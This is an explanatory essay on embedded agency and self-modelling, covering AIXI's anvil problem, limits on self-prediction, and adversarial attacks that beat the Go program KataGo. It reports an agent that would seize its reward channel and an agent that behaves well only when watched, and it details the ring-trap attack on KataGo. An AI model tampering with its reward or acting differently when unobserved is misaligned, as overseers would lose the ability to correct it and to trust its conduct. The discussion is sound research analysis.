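Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to a man called Alexei playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. A robot called Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear boundary between herself and her surroundings, is too small to hold a complete model of them, can improve herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. They call agents like Alexei dualistic, though the more common name is Cartesian, after Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the body. They call agents like Emmy embedded, and every real machine is in her position.

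### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. He said the same of AIXItl, a computable version limited to programs up to a certain length and running time. Neither can represent an outside event that changes how it computes its actions.

Some numbers show why the experiment could look attractive. Suppose a robot running AIXI has 100 steps left and earns 1 point per step, for a total of 100. It gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that dropping an anvil on its head would unlock 3 points per step. The experiment uses up one step. If the hypothesis is false, AIXI expects to go back to earning 1 point per step, so it values the experiment at

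0.01 × 297 + 0.99 × 99 ≈ 101

That is slightly better than 100, so the agent drops the anvil. An agent that knew the anvil would destroy it if the hypothesis was false would value the experiment at only 0.01 × 297, or about 3.

### Bensinger's three charges

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) makes the best-known case against AIXI as a model for real machines. He argues that AIXI believes it is immortal, cares only about its own inputs, and can't understand self-improvement.

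The first criticism rests on AIXI's preference for short programs. Suppose AIXI has received a long, complicated series of inputs. A program that reproduces the series and then stops for good when the anvil lands needs extra code to stop. Some shorter program reproduces the same series and continues. AIXI has never seen its inputs end, so it has no evidence against the shorter program.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) has since shown that AIXI can represent its death in one sense. Some of the programs AIXI considers get stuck and never produce another output, and no algorithm can filter them all out. AIXI's probabilities for its next input can therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the paper interprets the missing 0.03 as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. The paper proves that an agent with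 such beliefs acts just as if death meant a reward of 0 forever.

This refutes the claim that AIXI can't represent death, but it doesn't make AIXI's estimates of the danger accurate. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to a safe world and to one with a 10% chance of death at every step. If it survives 20 steps, the weight on the dangerous world falls from 50% to about 11%, because a survivor is more likely to be in the safe one. Only AIXI's own death could push the estimate the other way, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated chance of death on the path it takes goes to zero in the long run, however dangerous that path is. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

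In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It may be missing only because some of AIXI's programs have stopped making predictions.

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which action is best, but it can when death is treated as worth 0. After the subtraction, an agent that earned 0.6 points per step earns −0.4, while death is still worth 0, so dying becomes the better option. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety device, because such an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find out how. They concede that a suicidal agent would bring risks of its own.

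Bensinger's second criticism is that AIXI would seize control of its reward signal if it could, because it is designed only to maximize reward. That would be a serious problem for anyone using it, but it comes from rewarding an agent through a channel it can tamper with. An agent that understood its own hardware perfectly could have the same goal, and would probably be better at achieving it.

The third charge only partly applies to AIXI itself, whose choices are already the best it could make from what it knows, so a faster processor wouldn't improve them. Any real approximation of AIXI would choose better with more computation. But if it plans with AIXI's rule, it assumes that its later choices will be the best ones anyway, so it doesn't account for the benefit of an upgrade that would improve them or the harm of damage that would make them worse.

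### Souls, pain and fatal mistakes

Hutter's reply to the anvil problem is that many people have believed in immaterial souls and still looked after their bodies. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent needs a correct theory of its own mind to avoid harm. But pain and evolved fears of heights and snakes also protect people. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, whatever they believe about the soul. Most believers in souls also expect to die, even if they expect something to follow.

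In *The Problem with AIXI*, which Bensinger wrote partly as a dialogue, an invented defender of AIXI suggests that its designers could give it something like pain by having a person punish it whenever it starts to lift an anvil or wanders near a volcano. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers think is dangerous, and they may be wrong. It might also notice that people punish it only when they are watching, and it might still take the risk if it imagined a large enough prize.

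In the anvil example, expecting to lose 1 point for the experiment would be enough to deter AIXI. But if the imagined prize were 30 points per step, AIXI would value the experiment at about 128 points, and the punishment would have to exceed 27 points to deter it. An agent that expected the anvil to destroy it would value the same experiment at about 30 points, far below the 100 it could earn by leaving the anvil alone, so it wouldn't need a punishment.

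Sensors in the robot's body would work even when no one was watching it, and they would protect it from a lot of ordinary damage. They wouldn't help much with dangers that give no warning, such as a fault that corrupts its memory without triggering any sensor.

Defenders of AIXI also point out that any learner can make a fatal mistake in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a version of this for agents that explore enough to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because in some environments an action that has always failed will eventually be rewarded. Unless it receives nearly perfect rewards forever, the agent will with certainty either be destroyed or become so restricted that it can no longer destroy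 itself. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which explores less and has no such guarantee of optimality.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that lets a mentor choose its actions when it needs to explore. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to ask for help. Human children also rely on supervision. One reader told Bensinger that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago by mistakes like the anvil if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger agreed that putting an agent in its own world model may be necessary for avoiding such mistakes but isn't sufficient.

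This reply is correct, but a self-model can still be useful. A robot that sees an anvil crush another robot can conclude, without being crushed itself, that an anvil would crush it too, provided it knows that it is the same kind of thing. AIXI would see the other robot stop moving, but it cannot represent the idea that its own choices come from a similar machine.

Such an agent might still learn to protect its hardware. Another of Bensinger's readers imagined an AIXI running on several machines in different cities, all sharing their data. Whenever something destroyed one machine, the agent would lose its cameras and arms in that city. It could learn from this to protect its machines as useful equipment, though it might never work out that they were doing its thinking. But this requires spare machines and several survivable losses, which a single robot doesn't have.

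### Wyeth's repair

In 2024 Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, proposed a change to AIXI that might solve the anvil problem. The change concerns what AIXI should do after an action it wouldn't have chosen. AIXI's definition doesn't cover this case because AIXI always takes the action it chooses, but a physical machine might not, for example if an engineer was interfering with its circuits.

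AIXI could simply accept whatever it did and plan from there, but it would then learn nothing about its hardware from actions that someone else had caused. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend whose bad moves reveal nothing about the rules.

Wyeth's agent ignores its record of what it did. At every step, it uses its past inputs to recompute what AIXI would have done:

a*ₜ = AIXI(a*₁e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁)

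Here e is an input (an observation and a reward) and a* is a recomputed action. The agent works out the first action AIXI would have taken, uses that and the first input to work out the second, and continues up to the present. It then plans as AIXI would if this recomputed history were its real one.

Suppose a robot keeps trying to lift its arm, and an engineer sometimes holds a magnet near its processor, which makes the robot lower the arm instead. The two versions would remember this differently:

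| | Obvious version | Wyeth's version |
|---|---|---|
| No magnet | Chose "lift", saw arm rise | Chose "lift", saw arm rise |
| Magnet nearby | Chose "lower", saw arm fall | Chose "lift", saw arm fall |

In the obvious version, the arm's movement always matches the recorded choice, so there is no discrepancy to explain. In Wyeth's version, "lift" sometimes lowers the arm, and the simplest explanation is that a magnet near the processor interferes. AIXI's hypotheses already include this explanation because it is an ordinary computable rule about the world. As the agent learns more about how its processor affects its arm, it can infer that an anvil would also interfere, but more severely and permanently.

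Wyeth proved part of this formally. Let μ be the real world, f a computable rule for tampering with the agent's actions, and μ_f an imaginary world with that tampering built into its rules. Wyeth's agent, acting in μ while f alters its actions, receives the same inputs with the same probabilities as an ordinary AIXI acting in μ_f without tampering. It therefore earns the same expected reward, and handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other computable feature of its surroundings.

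The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn about anvils in time. Wyeth's argument that it will is informal and assumes that engineers first tamper with the agent harmlessly in a controlled setting, while it also learns about the outside world. The agent still can't represent its choices as the product of a physical brain. It models damage as something that comes between its choices and their effects.

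Even so, the repair works by adding a self-model. The agent represents what it would have chosen, compares this with what happened, and uses the difference to protect itself. This self-model is much narrower than one that includes what the agent is and where it runs.

How the agent would respond to gains in computing power is unresolved. A real agent could only approximate AIXI's choices, and a faster processor would improve the approximation. After an upgrade, the agent might recompute its earlier choices, find that they were poor, and attribute them to tampering. It could then conclude that more computing power means less tampering, and look for more of it. Wyeth couldn't prove that this would happen, because the approximations might not improve steadily. Improvement is also harder for an agent to foresee than damage, because if it could already work out what a much cleverer version of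 itself would choose, it wouldn't need the upgrade.

### Putting the agent into the model

A more direct solution is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. This causes a new problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

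Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. So a proof of the statement would guarantee that it was true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then implies that the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. AIXI never makes this mistake, because it treats its choice as coming from outside the world.

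Researchers had generally assumed that a version of AIXI that simply predicted its own actions would fail too. But when introducing *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he couldn't find a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. In the paper itself, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study "joint AIXI", which, unlike Self-AIXI, predicts its actions and inputs as a single sequence.

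One test of joint AIXI uses perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and gets the same digit back. Ordinary AIXI can't go wrong here for long. If the copying rule takes a ten-bit program, AIXI gives the full record of inputs a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, however long the record gets. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct inputs falls towards zero, and it never becomes reliably confident that the next input will copy its action.

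Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities fixes this case. Like AIXI's, they can add up to less than 1, and rescaling makes them add up to exactly 1. Suppose joint AIXI gives the right digit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong digit 0.001, with the rest missing. After rescaling, the right digit gets 0.6/0.601, or 99.8%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. So in the long run, the original version's mistake with the copied digits is leaving too much probability for getting no digit at all, rather than expecting the wrong one. Martin and colleagues would interpret this as overestimating the chance of death.

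The failure doesn't show that joint AIXI would do badly in normal use. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions to defeat the predictor, and no computer program could generate the sequence that does so. A working agent picks its own actions to earn rewards, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a sequence. The positive result is also limited, because its proof doesn't cover environments with any randomness. The proof also assumes that the inputs never end, so it can't settle whether the agent would avoid an anvil. A version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles avoids the learning problem, but it still assumes unlimited computation.

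### What a Cartesian agent can and can't do

A Cartesian agent can look after most of its body. It can learn that a worn gripper drops things and replace the gripper, because the gripper affects what the agent observes. The robots that learned to walk with a damaged leg faced this kind of problem, since their computers still worked. The agent has trouble with the parts that choose its actions. An agent following AIXI's rule plans as if all its later choices will be good, even if its processor is failing, so it has no reason to repair the processor unless the fault also shows up in its inputs. For the same reason, it sees no value in an upgrade that only improves its choices.

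Such an agent has particular trouble noticing when its memory has been tampered with. AIXI treats its history of actions and inputs as exact. If someone edits the stored history, AIXI looks for a world that would have produced the edited version and never considers that the record might be false. Training may not help much because, as Bensinger remarks, an agent can't learn from tampering that makes it forget the tampering. Wyeth's repair doesn't cover this case either, since it recomputes past actions from stored inputs and assumes those inputs are correct.

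None of this matters for proving theorems. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what happens to the machine that found it, and the same is true of a calculation of whether a bridge will hold. A Cartesian theorem prover might lose a day's work in a power cut that it didn't plan for, but its operators can save its progress and look after the hardware. It could even design a faster computer than the one it runs on, because a computer's speed is an ordinary fact about the world, but it wouldn't expect to think any better after moving to the new one.

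## Can any reasoner predict itself completely?

A reasoner that can react to its own predictions cannot predict itself completely. It can include itself in its world model, but the model has to leave something out. The proofs are short, and people sometimes overestimate how much they rule out.

### The contrarian program

A program can be written to announce whether its next output will be 0 or 1, then read that announcement and print the other digit, so the announcement is always wrong. Making the program smarter or faster wouldn't help, because the last step reverses any announcement, however the program chose it.

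*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) expresses the task as an equation, P = A, where P is the prediction and A is the action. The contrarian does the opposite of what is predicted, so A = not-P. A correct forecast would then require P = not-P, which has no solution, and more information wouldn't help. If the forecaster prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer, everyone, including the forecaster, can work out that the action will be 1. An observer who keeps quiet can predict this correctly, but the forecaster can't announce 1 without making it false.

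Most ways of responding to a prediction still allow some prediction to come true when announced. If the action depends on the prediction P by some rule f, the forecaster needs a solution to P = f(P). With two options, there are four possible rules: always 0, always 1, do as predicted, and do the opposite. Only the last has no solution. Even with a great many options, about 63% of all possible rules have at least one solution, so Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic in expecting such equations to be unsolvable in general.

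A forecast can also be correct when a higher forecast would lead to a lower result. Suppose a student relaxes when she expects to do well, so that a forecast of P% leads to a score of (90 − P/2)%. She can correctly forecast 60%, since 90 − 60/2 = 60.

### Having one's own source code

It might seem that a program can't contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on. In fact it can. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that a program can obtain its own complete source code and use it in any calculation. The trick is to store half of the description and rebuild the rest from it, as in this instruction:

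Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. A program can write out its own code in the same way. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note in *Reflective Oracles* that the theorem also makes it possible to write two programs that each have the other's code.

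This lets the contrarian take any forecaster that is supposed to work on every program, run it on the contrarian's own code, and print the opposite of the result.

A program that has its own code may still not know what it will print. For example, it might be written to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π and print 1 if the digit is odd. The program can read every instruction, but it has to do the calculation, or an equivalent one, to learn the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes this as uncertainty about a logical fact, which more thinking can resolve without new observations. A language model with a file of all its own weights would be in much the same position.

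### Limits of time and space

Perhaps a program could forecast itself by calculating faster than it normally runs. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses a proof by Hartmanis and Stearns to show that no general method can do this. Consider all the programs that answer 0 or 1 within a time limit T, with silence counting as 0. Number them, and give each program those numbers as inputs. The answers might begin like this:

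| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Program 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

A contrarian program takes a number k, forecasts program k's answer to input k, and gives the opposite answer. Its answers are 1, 0, 1 and so on, the opposite of the diagonal, so it differs from each program k in the list on input k. If the forecasts took no longer than T, the contrarian would also finish in time, since reversing an answer takes almost no work. It would then be in the list and have to differ from itself, which is impossible. So any method that forecasts all these programs correctly must sometimes take longer than T.

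Lloyd concludes that it is less efficient to simulate oneself than to be oneself. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that no method is faster for *every* program. If a program counts to a million and then prints 0, anyone can predict its output by reading the last line. Lloyd's own example also involves a shortcut. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, and he could have predicted it too from his past orders.

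Shortcuts like this may be rare when the aim is to predict exact outputs. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that predicting most programs takes something close to a step-by-step simulation, however much time the predictor has. They couldn't settle the conjecture, partly because it is hard to find the right formal version of it. They also point out that astronomers can predict a gas planet's orbit without tracking its molecules. A reasoner might similarly forecast its success rate without forecasting each answer.

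Memory size imposes a separate limit. A computer with three bits of memory can be in eight different states. If it uses two of those bits to track the state of all three, the two bits can distinguish only four states, so some of the eight must look the same. The same holds at any size, because N bits have 2^N states and any smaller part has fewer. Source code avoids this problem because it stays fixed while the memory changes. A machine could still track itself exactly if it used only a few of its possible states, for instance because most of its memory was always blank.

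A program that begins by running a complete copy of itself never gets to its next step, because the copy begins by running another copy, and so on.

As Lloyd notes, an operating system has to allocate memory and processor time to itself as well as to other programs. It can do this without a copy of itself, using a few facts about its own needs, even though it cannot predict the results of its algorithms without running them.

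### Popper and MacKay

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor can't fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers describe three arguments. Two are roughly about space: a predictor can't describe its own act of describing, and it can't contain enough information about itself. The third relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system including basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it held by then.

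Rummens and Cuypers reply that engineers could build a better predictor that answers mathematical questions with an error message, a response it could easily foresee. They add that Popper seems to admit that his arguments aren't fully convincing. Izolda Takács has since defended the stronger claim that a physical agent's prediction of itself is "objectively impossible". This can't be true of every prediction, since people often say they will have coffee and then have it.

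In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), the brain researcher Donald MacKay made a different argument about belief. He imagined a super-scientist who could write down exactly what was happening in someone's brain. If the description covered only the person's breathing, the scientist could allow for how the excitement of reading it would change that breathing. But if it covered the part of the brain that was about to take in the description, believing it would change that part and make the description out of date. MacKay concluded that such a description isn't "the truth", even if onlookers can rely on it, because the truth is "something that anyone would be right to believe".

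One objection is that the scientist may be able to find a forecast that stays correct after the person reads it. "You will read this and then choose tea" could be correct for someone who likes tea and doesn't mind being predictable. MacKay thought the scientist couldn't allow in advance for the effect of reading the forecast, but that is true only when P = f(P) has no solution, where f(P) is what happens after the person reads forecast P.

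MacKay's account of truth is also doubtful. He required a true forecast to stay true whether or not the person it describes sees or believes it. But "Anna doesn't know about her surprise party" can be true, even though it would become false if Anna learned it. Rummens and Cuypers also find the requirement implausible. MacKay's argument does show that some forecasts are accurate only as long as nobody tells the person they describe.

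### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

Löb's theorem also limits a reasoner's ability to know that its conclusions will be true when it can't foresee what they will be.

Let S be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules for proving statements) strong enough for arithmetic. To establish that everything it proves is true, S would have to prove "if S proves A, then A" for every statement A. Löb's theorem shows that S can prove this for a particular A only if S can also prove A. The theorem's proof uses a statement L that refers to itself: "if S proves L, then A".

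1. If S proves L, it can also verify that it has done so, and together these give a proof of A. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
2. Suppose S also proves "if S proves A, then A". Combining the two gives "if S proves L, then A".
3. That statement is L, so S has now proved L.
4. S can verify that it has proved L, and A follows.

If S trusted its proofs of every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't have blanket trust in itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements.

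*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes how this could hamper a machine that may act only when it has proved a certain statement. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof. The machine now knows that the statement is provable, but it can't infer that the statement is true. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. It has the same problem with its own work if it finds a short proof that a proof exists, but the proof itself is too long to write down.

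The problem is worse for an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose it acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it designs a faster version of itself that follows the same rule in the same formal system. It can prove that the successor will act only on proofs of safety. But to conclude that those actions will be safe, it has to trust every such proof without seeing it, which Löb's theorem rules out. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation could then prove less than the one before.

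Weaver considers letting the machine act on a proof that a statement is provable, as well as on a proof of the statement itself. That solves the assistant's case, but other cases remain. For example, the machine might prove that it could prove each step of an endless process safe, but still be unable to infer that every step is safe. His own proposal adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. The system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule that assertible statements are true, so it can endorse all its own reasoning only in this weaker sense.

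None of this prevents a system from checking its work. DeepSeek's mathematical model checks particular proofs, which Löb's theorem allows. The obstacle arises for agents that require a proof of safety before they act, and people rarely require one. Engineers trust arithmetic because it has worked, not because its soundness can be proved from within, and an agent could likewise accept strong evidence that its successor is safe.

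### Answering the contrarian with a coin flip

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by predicting probabilities instead of definite outputs. They imagine an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A *reflective* oracle can be asked whether a program's chance of printing 1 is above some value p. It must answer yes if the chance is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

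Suppose the contrarian program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of printing 1 is above 50%, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the chance were 70%, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always print 0, so the chance would be zero. If it were 30%, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always print 1, so the chance would be 100%. The only consistent chance is 50%, which the oracle produces by answering yes at random half the time. If the query were about 80% instead, the consistent chance would be 80%, and the oracle would have to answer yes 20% of the time.

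Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently, even about programs that consult it. The 50% forecast is correct, but it doesn't reveal which digit the contrarian will print next.

No program can work as a reflective oracle, but Wyeth and Hutter find it encouraging that one can be approximated. For some reflective oracles, an algorithm can give answers that eventually settle on the right ones, but in general nobody can tell when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* raises another difficulty: agents using this method to predict one another must all share the same oracle, and it is hard to see why they would.

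### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues found a method, the "logical inductor", that an ordinary computer could run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them every day. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The inductor must set its prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If its estimates of its own probabilities kept being wrong in a recognisable pattern, a trader could profit from the pattern forever, so such patterns have to fade.

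They prove that, for any sequence of statements that a program can list efficiently, the inductor's beliefs about its current probabilities become accurate in the long run. After enough days, if it gives the day's statement a probability of 75%, it is nearly certain that this probability is between 70% and 80%. It may stay unsure when the probability is almost exactly on a boundary of the range, and this uncertainty saves it from the contrarian.

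The statement "today's probability for this statement is below 80%" refers to the probability that a logical inductor assigns to it. At a price of 70 cents the statement would be true, so traders would buy and push the price up, while at 90 cents it would be false, so they would sell. Over successive daily versions of the statement, the inductor's probability approaches 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how confident you are that your confidence in this claim will be below 80% tomorrow at ten.

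The inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it learned that it would later assign a statement a probability of at least 90%, it would assign at least about 90% now. This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because the trust is approximate and falls short of proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the self-trust result lets the inductor access its later beliefs only with limited precision. If its axioms are consistent, the inductor also learns to expect no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a program can specify, but it never becomes certain that no proof of any length contains one.

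These guarantees hold only in the long run, the bounds on how long that takes are poor, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. The algorithm shows how a reasoner could rationally trust its later beliefs without proving them sound, but it doesn't make decisions, so an agent would still need a rule for when to approve a successor.

### What a self-model can leave out

Highly capable reasoning can't require a complete self-model, because no capable reasoner could have one. A reasoner flexible enough to read a forecast of its next answer and do the opposite can't predict all its outputs, whereas a program that always prints 0 can. Greater capability therefore makes complete self-prediction harder.

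The self-models that seem useful fall far short of complete self-prediction. The programmer with the concurrency bug has to know whether her chance of failing alone is above 11%, and a robot planning a route has to know how far its battery will take it. Neither has to predict every keystroke or calculation along the way. Making these predictions doesn't by itself make them false.

Even the contrarian can have an accurate self-model of this kind. It can correctly report that it will print whichever digit it doesn't announce, and that its announcements will always be wrong.

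## Which superhuman problem solvers have no representation of themselves?

Several programs with no concept of themselves solve problems far better than people can. They are all specialists, though, and most monitor their own work in some small way. No general-purpose system is a clear example yet, because the most capable ones are language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about language models.

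### Chess engines

Stockfish has become stronger while relying less on human chess knowledge. In version 16.1, its developers removed the last hand-written rules for evaluating positions, so it now evaluates them only with neural networks. The program's search saves time by skipping lines of play that can't affect its choice of move. Version 19 is rated up to 44 points higher than version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56% against it.

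Two parts of the program do depend on its own processing. When it plays against a clock, it searches for longer if the move it ranks first keeps changing. Since 2024 it has also kept a table of how far its quick evaluations have differed from the results of deeper search in positions with similar pawn structures. If it has been overrating such positions by a quarter of a pawn, it lowers its quick score for the next one.

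That table records the program's own errors, so on a generous definition it is a tiny self-model, like the lookup table that gave calibrated confidence. The developers add a feature like this only if the program wins more games with it in testing, so the table presumably helps a little. But Stockfish was far stronger than any person before it had the table, and the table doesn't give it a self-concept.

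### Logic solvers, AlphaFold and evolution

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes the whole formula true. If there isn't one, it can prove that. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs. A formula with 300 variables has more possible assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the solver can't try them all. It guesses a value for a variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a rule against that combination.

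In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method to find out whether whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. This can be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and no person could have found it by hand.

The rules that a solver adds are facts about the formula. But most modern solvers also track which variables were involved in recent contradictions, and many restart the search when it seems to be going badly. This is self-monitoring, although the solver has no representation of itself as something that searches.

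AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules. It estimates how accurate its prediction is likely to be for each part of a structure, and uses these estimates to choose among candidate structures. AlphaFold therefore monitors its own predictions, although it has no self-concept.

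Evolution represents nothing, including itself. It only keeps variants that happen to reproduce well, yet it has produced enzymes that carry out about a million reactions a second. It also can't plan, so each small change has to work at the time. As a result, the nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down to the chest and back up the neck, a detour of several metres. Evolution shows that trial and error can find superb designs without a self-model, but the process took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms.

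### What people supply

One objection to these examples is that people provide the self-knowledge that the programs lack. A chess player decides when to consult Stockfish and uses it only for chess. An engineer stops a logic solver that has run for a week and tries another. A biologist sees that AlphaFold's confidence score is low for part of a protein and does an experiment instead.

The objection is right that a system working alone on varied problems would have to make these decisions itself, and information about solvers can help it do so. Suppose solver A takes 10 seconds on formulas from chip design and 1,000 seconds on formulas from timetabling, while solver B takes 200 seconds on either. If the two kinds are equally common, A averages 505 seconds and B averages 200. Someone who knows both solvers' strengths can use A for chip design and B for timetabling, which averages 105 seconds.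 A program called SATzilla chooses among several solvers by predicting from a formula's features how long each will take. It won several categories of an international solver competition in 2007.

Whether SATzilla has a self-model depends on whether the solvers it chooses from count as part of it, since its predictions are about those solvers. Either way, the solvers don't use the predictions when they solve a problem. The objection therefore gives good reason to think that self-knowledge is useful for choosing among tasks and methods, but it doesn't show that solving a given problem requires it.

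### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

A specialist can also fail badly at its own speciality. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by setting a trap for a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best human players, but it lost to human amateurs.

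The attacker forms a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save its stones at many points but doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. The strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

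KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its practice games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then attacked a later version of KataGo and tested two other defences. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual kind was bad at following large shapes.

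| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Practice from ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The trained defences worked well against attacks KataGo had practised against, but failed against variants that look much the same to a person. They still made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

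### Would a self-model have helped KataGo?

KataGo already forecast its own success by estimating its chance of winning, and that estimate was badly wrong. The same network produces the estimate and guides the choice of moves, and it learned to do both from the same games. If neither side in those games was able to attack a ring, a separate monitor trained on them would probably also have predicted that KataGo handles rings well.

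Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that reasons identically puts little pressure on a program to explore unusual strategies. They propose training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using methods that maintain a variety of opponents. People resist the trap without needing to know anything about themselves, because they know that a ring of stones in Go dies like any other group once it has no empty points next to it.

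More search isn't a practical substitute either. With ten million search steps per move, KataGo still lost most of its games, and each move takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

But KataGo might have lost fewer games if it had a record of its own results. It doesn't learn from one match to the next, so it can keep falling for the same trap. If it remembered that it had been 99% sure of winning each of 20 games against this opponent and had lost 19 of them, it could conclude that its confidence was worthless here. If it also noticed that it kept losing rings, it could stop building them, as a human player who was bad at defending them might.

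But to detect this, KataGo would need to recognise rings, which Tseng and colleagues say these programs fail to represent. Otherwise, it could predict that it would lose but not identify what to change. Better knowledge of Go therefore seems to be the main remedy, though the extra training tried so far has been too narrow to provide it.

### The AI mathematics of 2026

Some mathematical systems come closer to general reasoning. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, could only do geometry, but it solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, about as many as an average gold medallist. It includes a language model trained only on about 100 million computer-generated geometry problems, so the training data contained no English sentences and no descriptions of language models.

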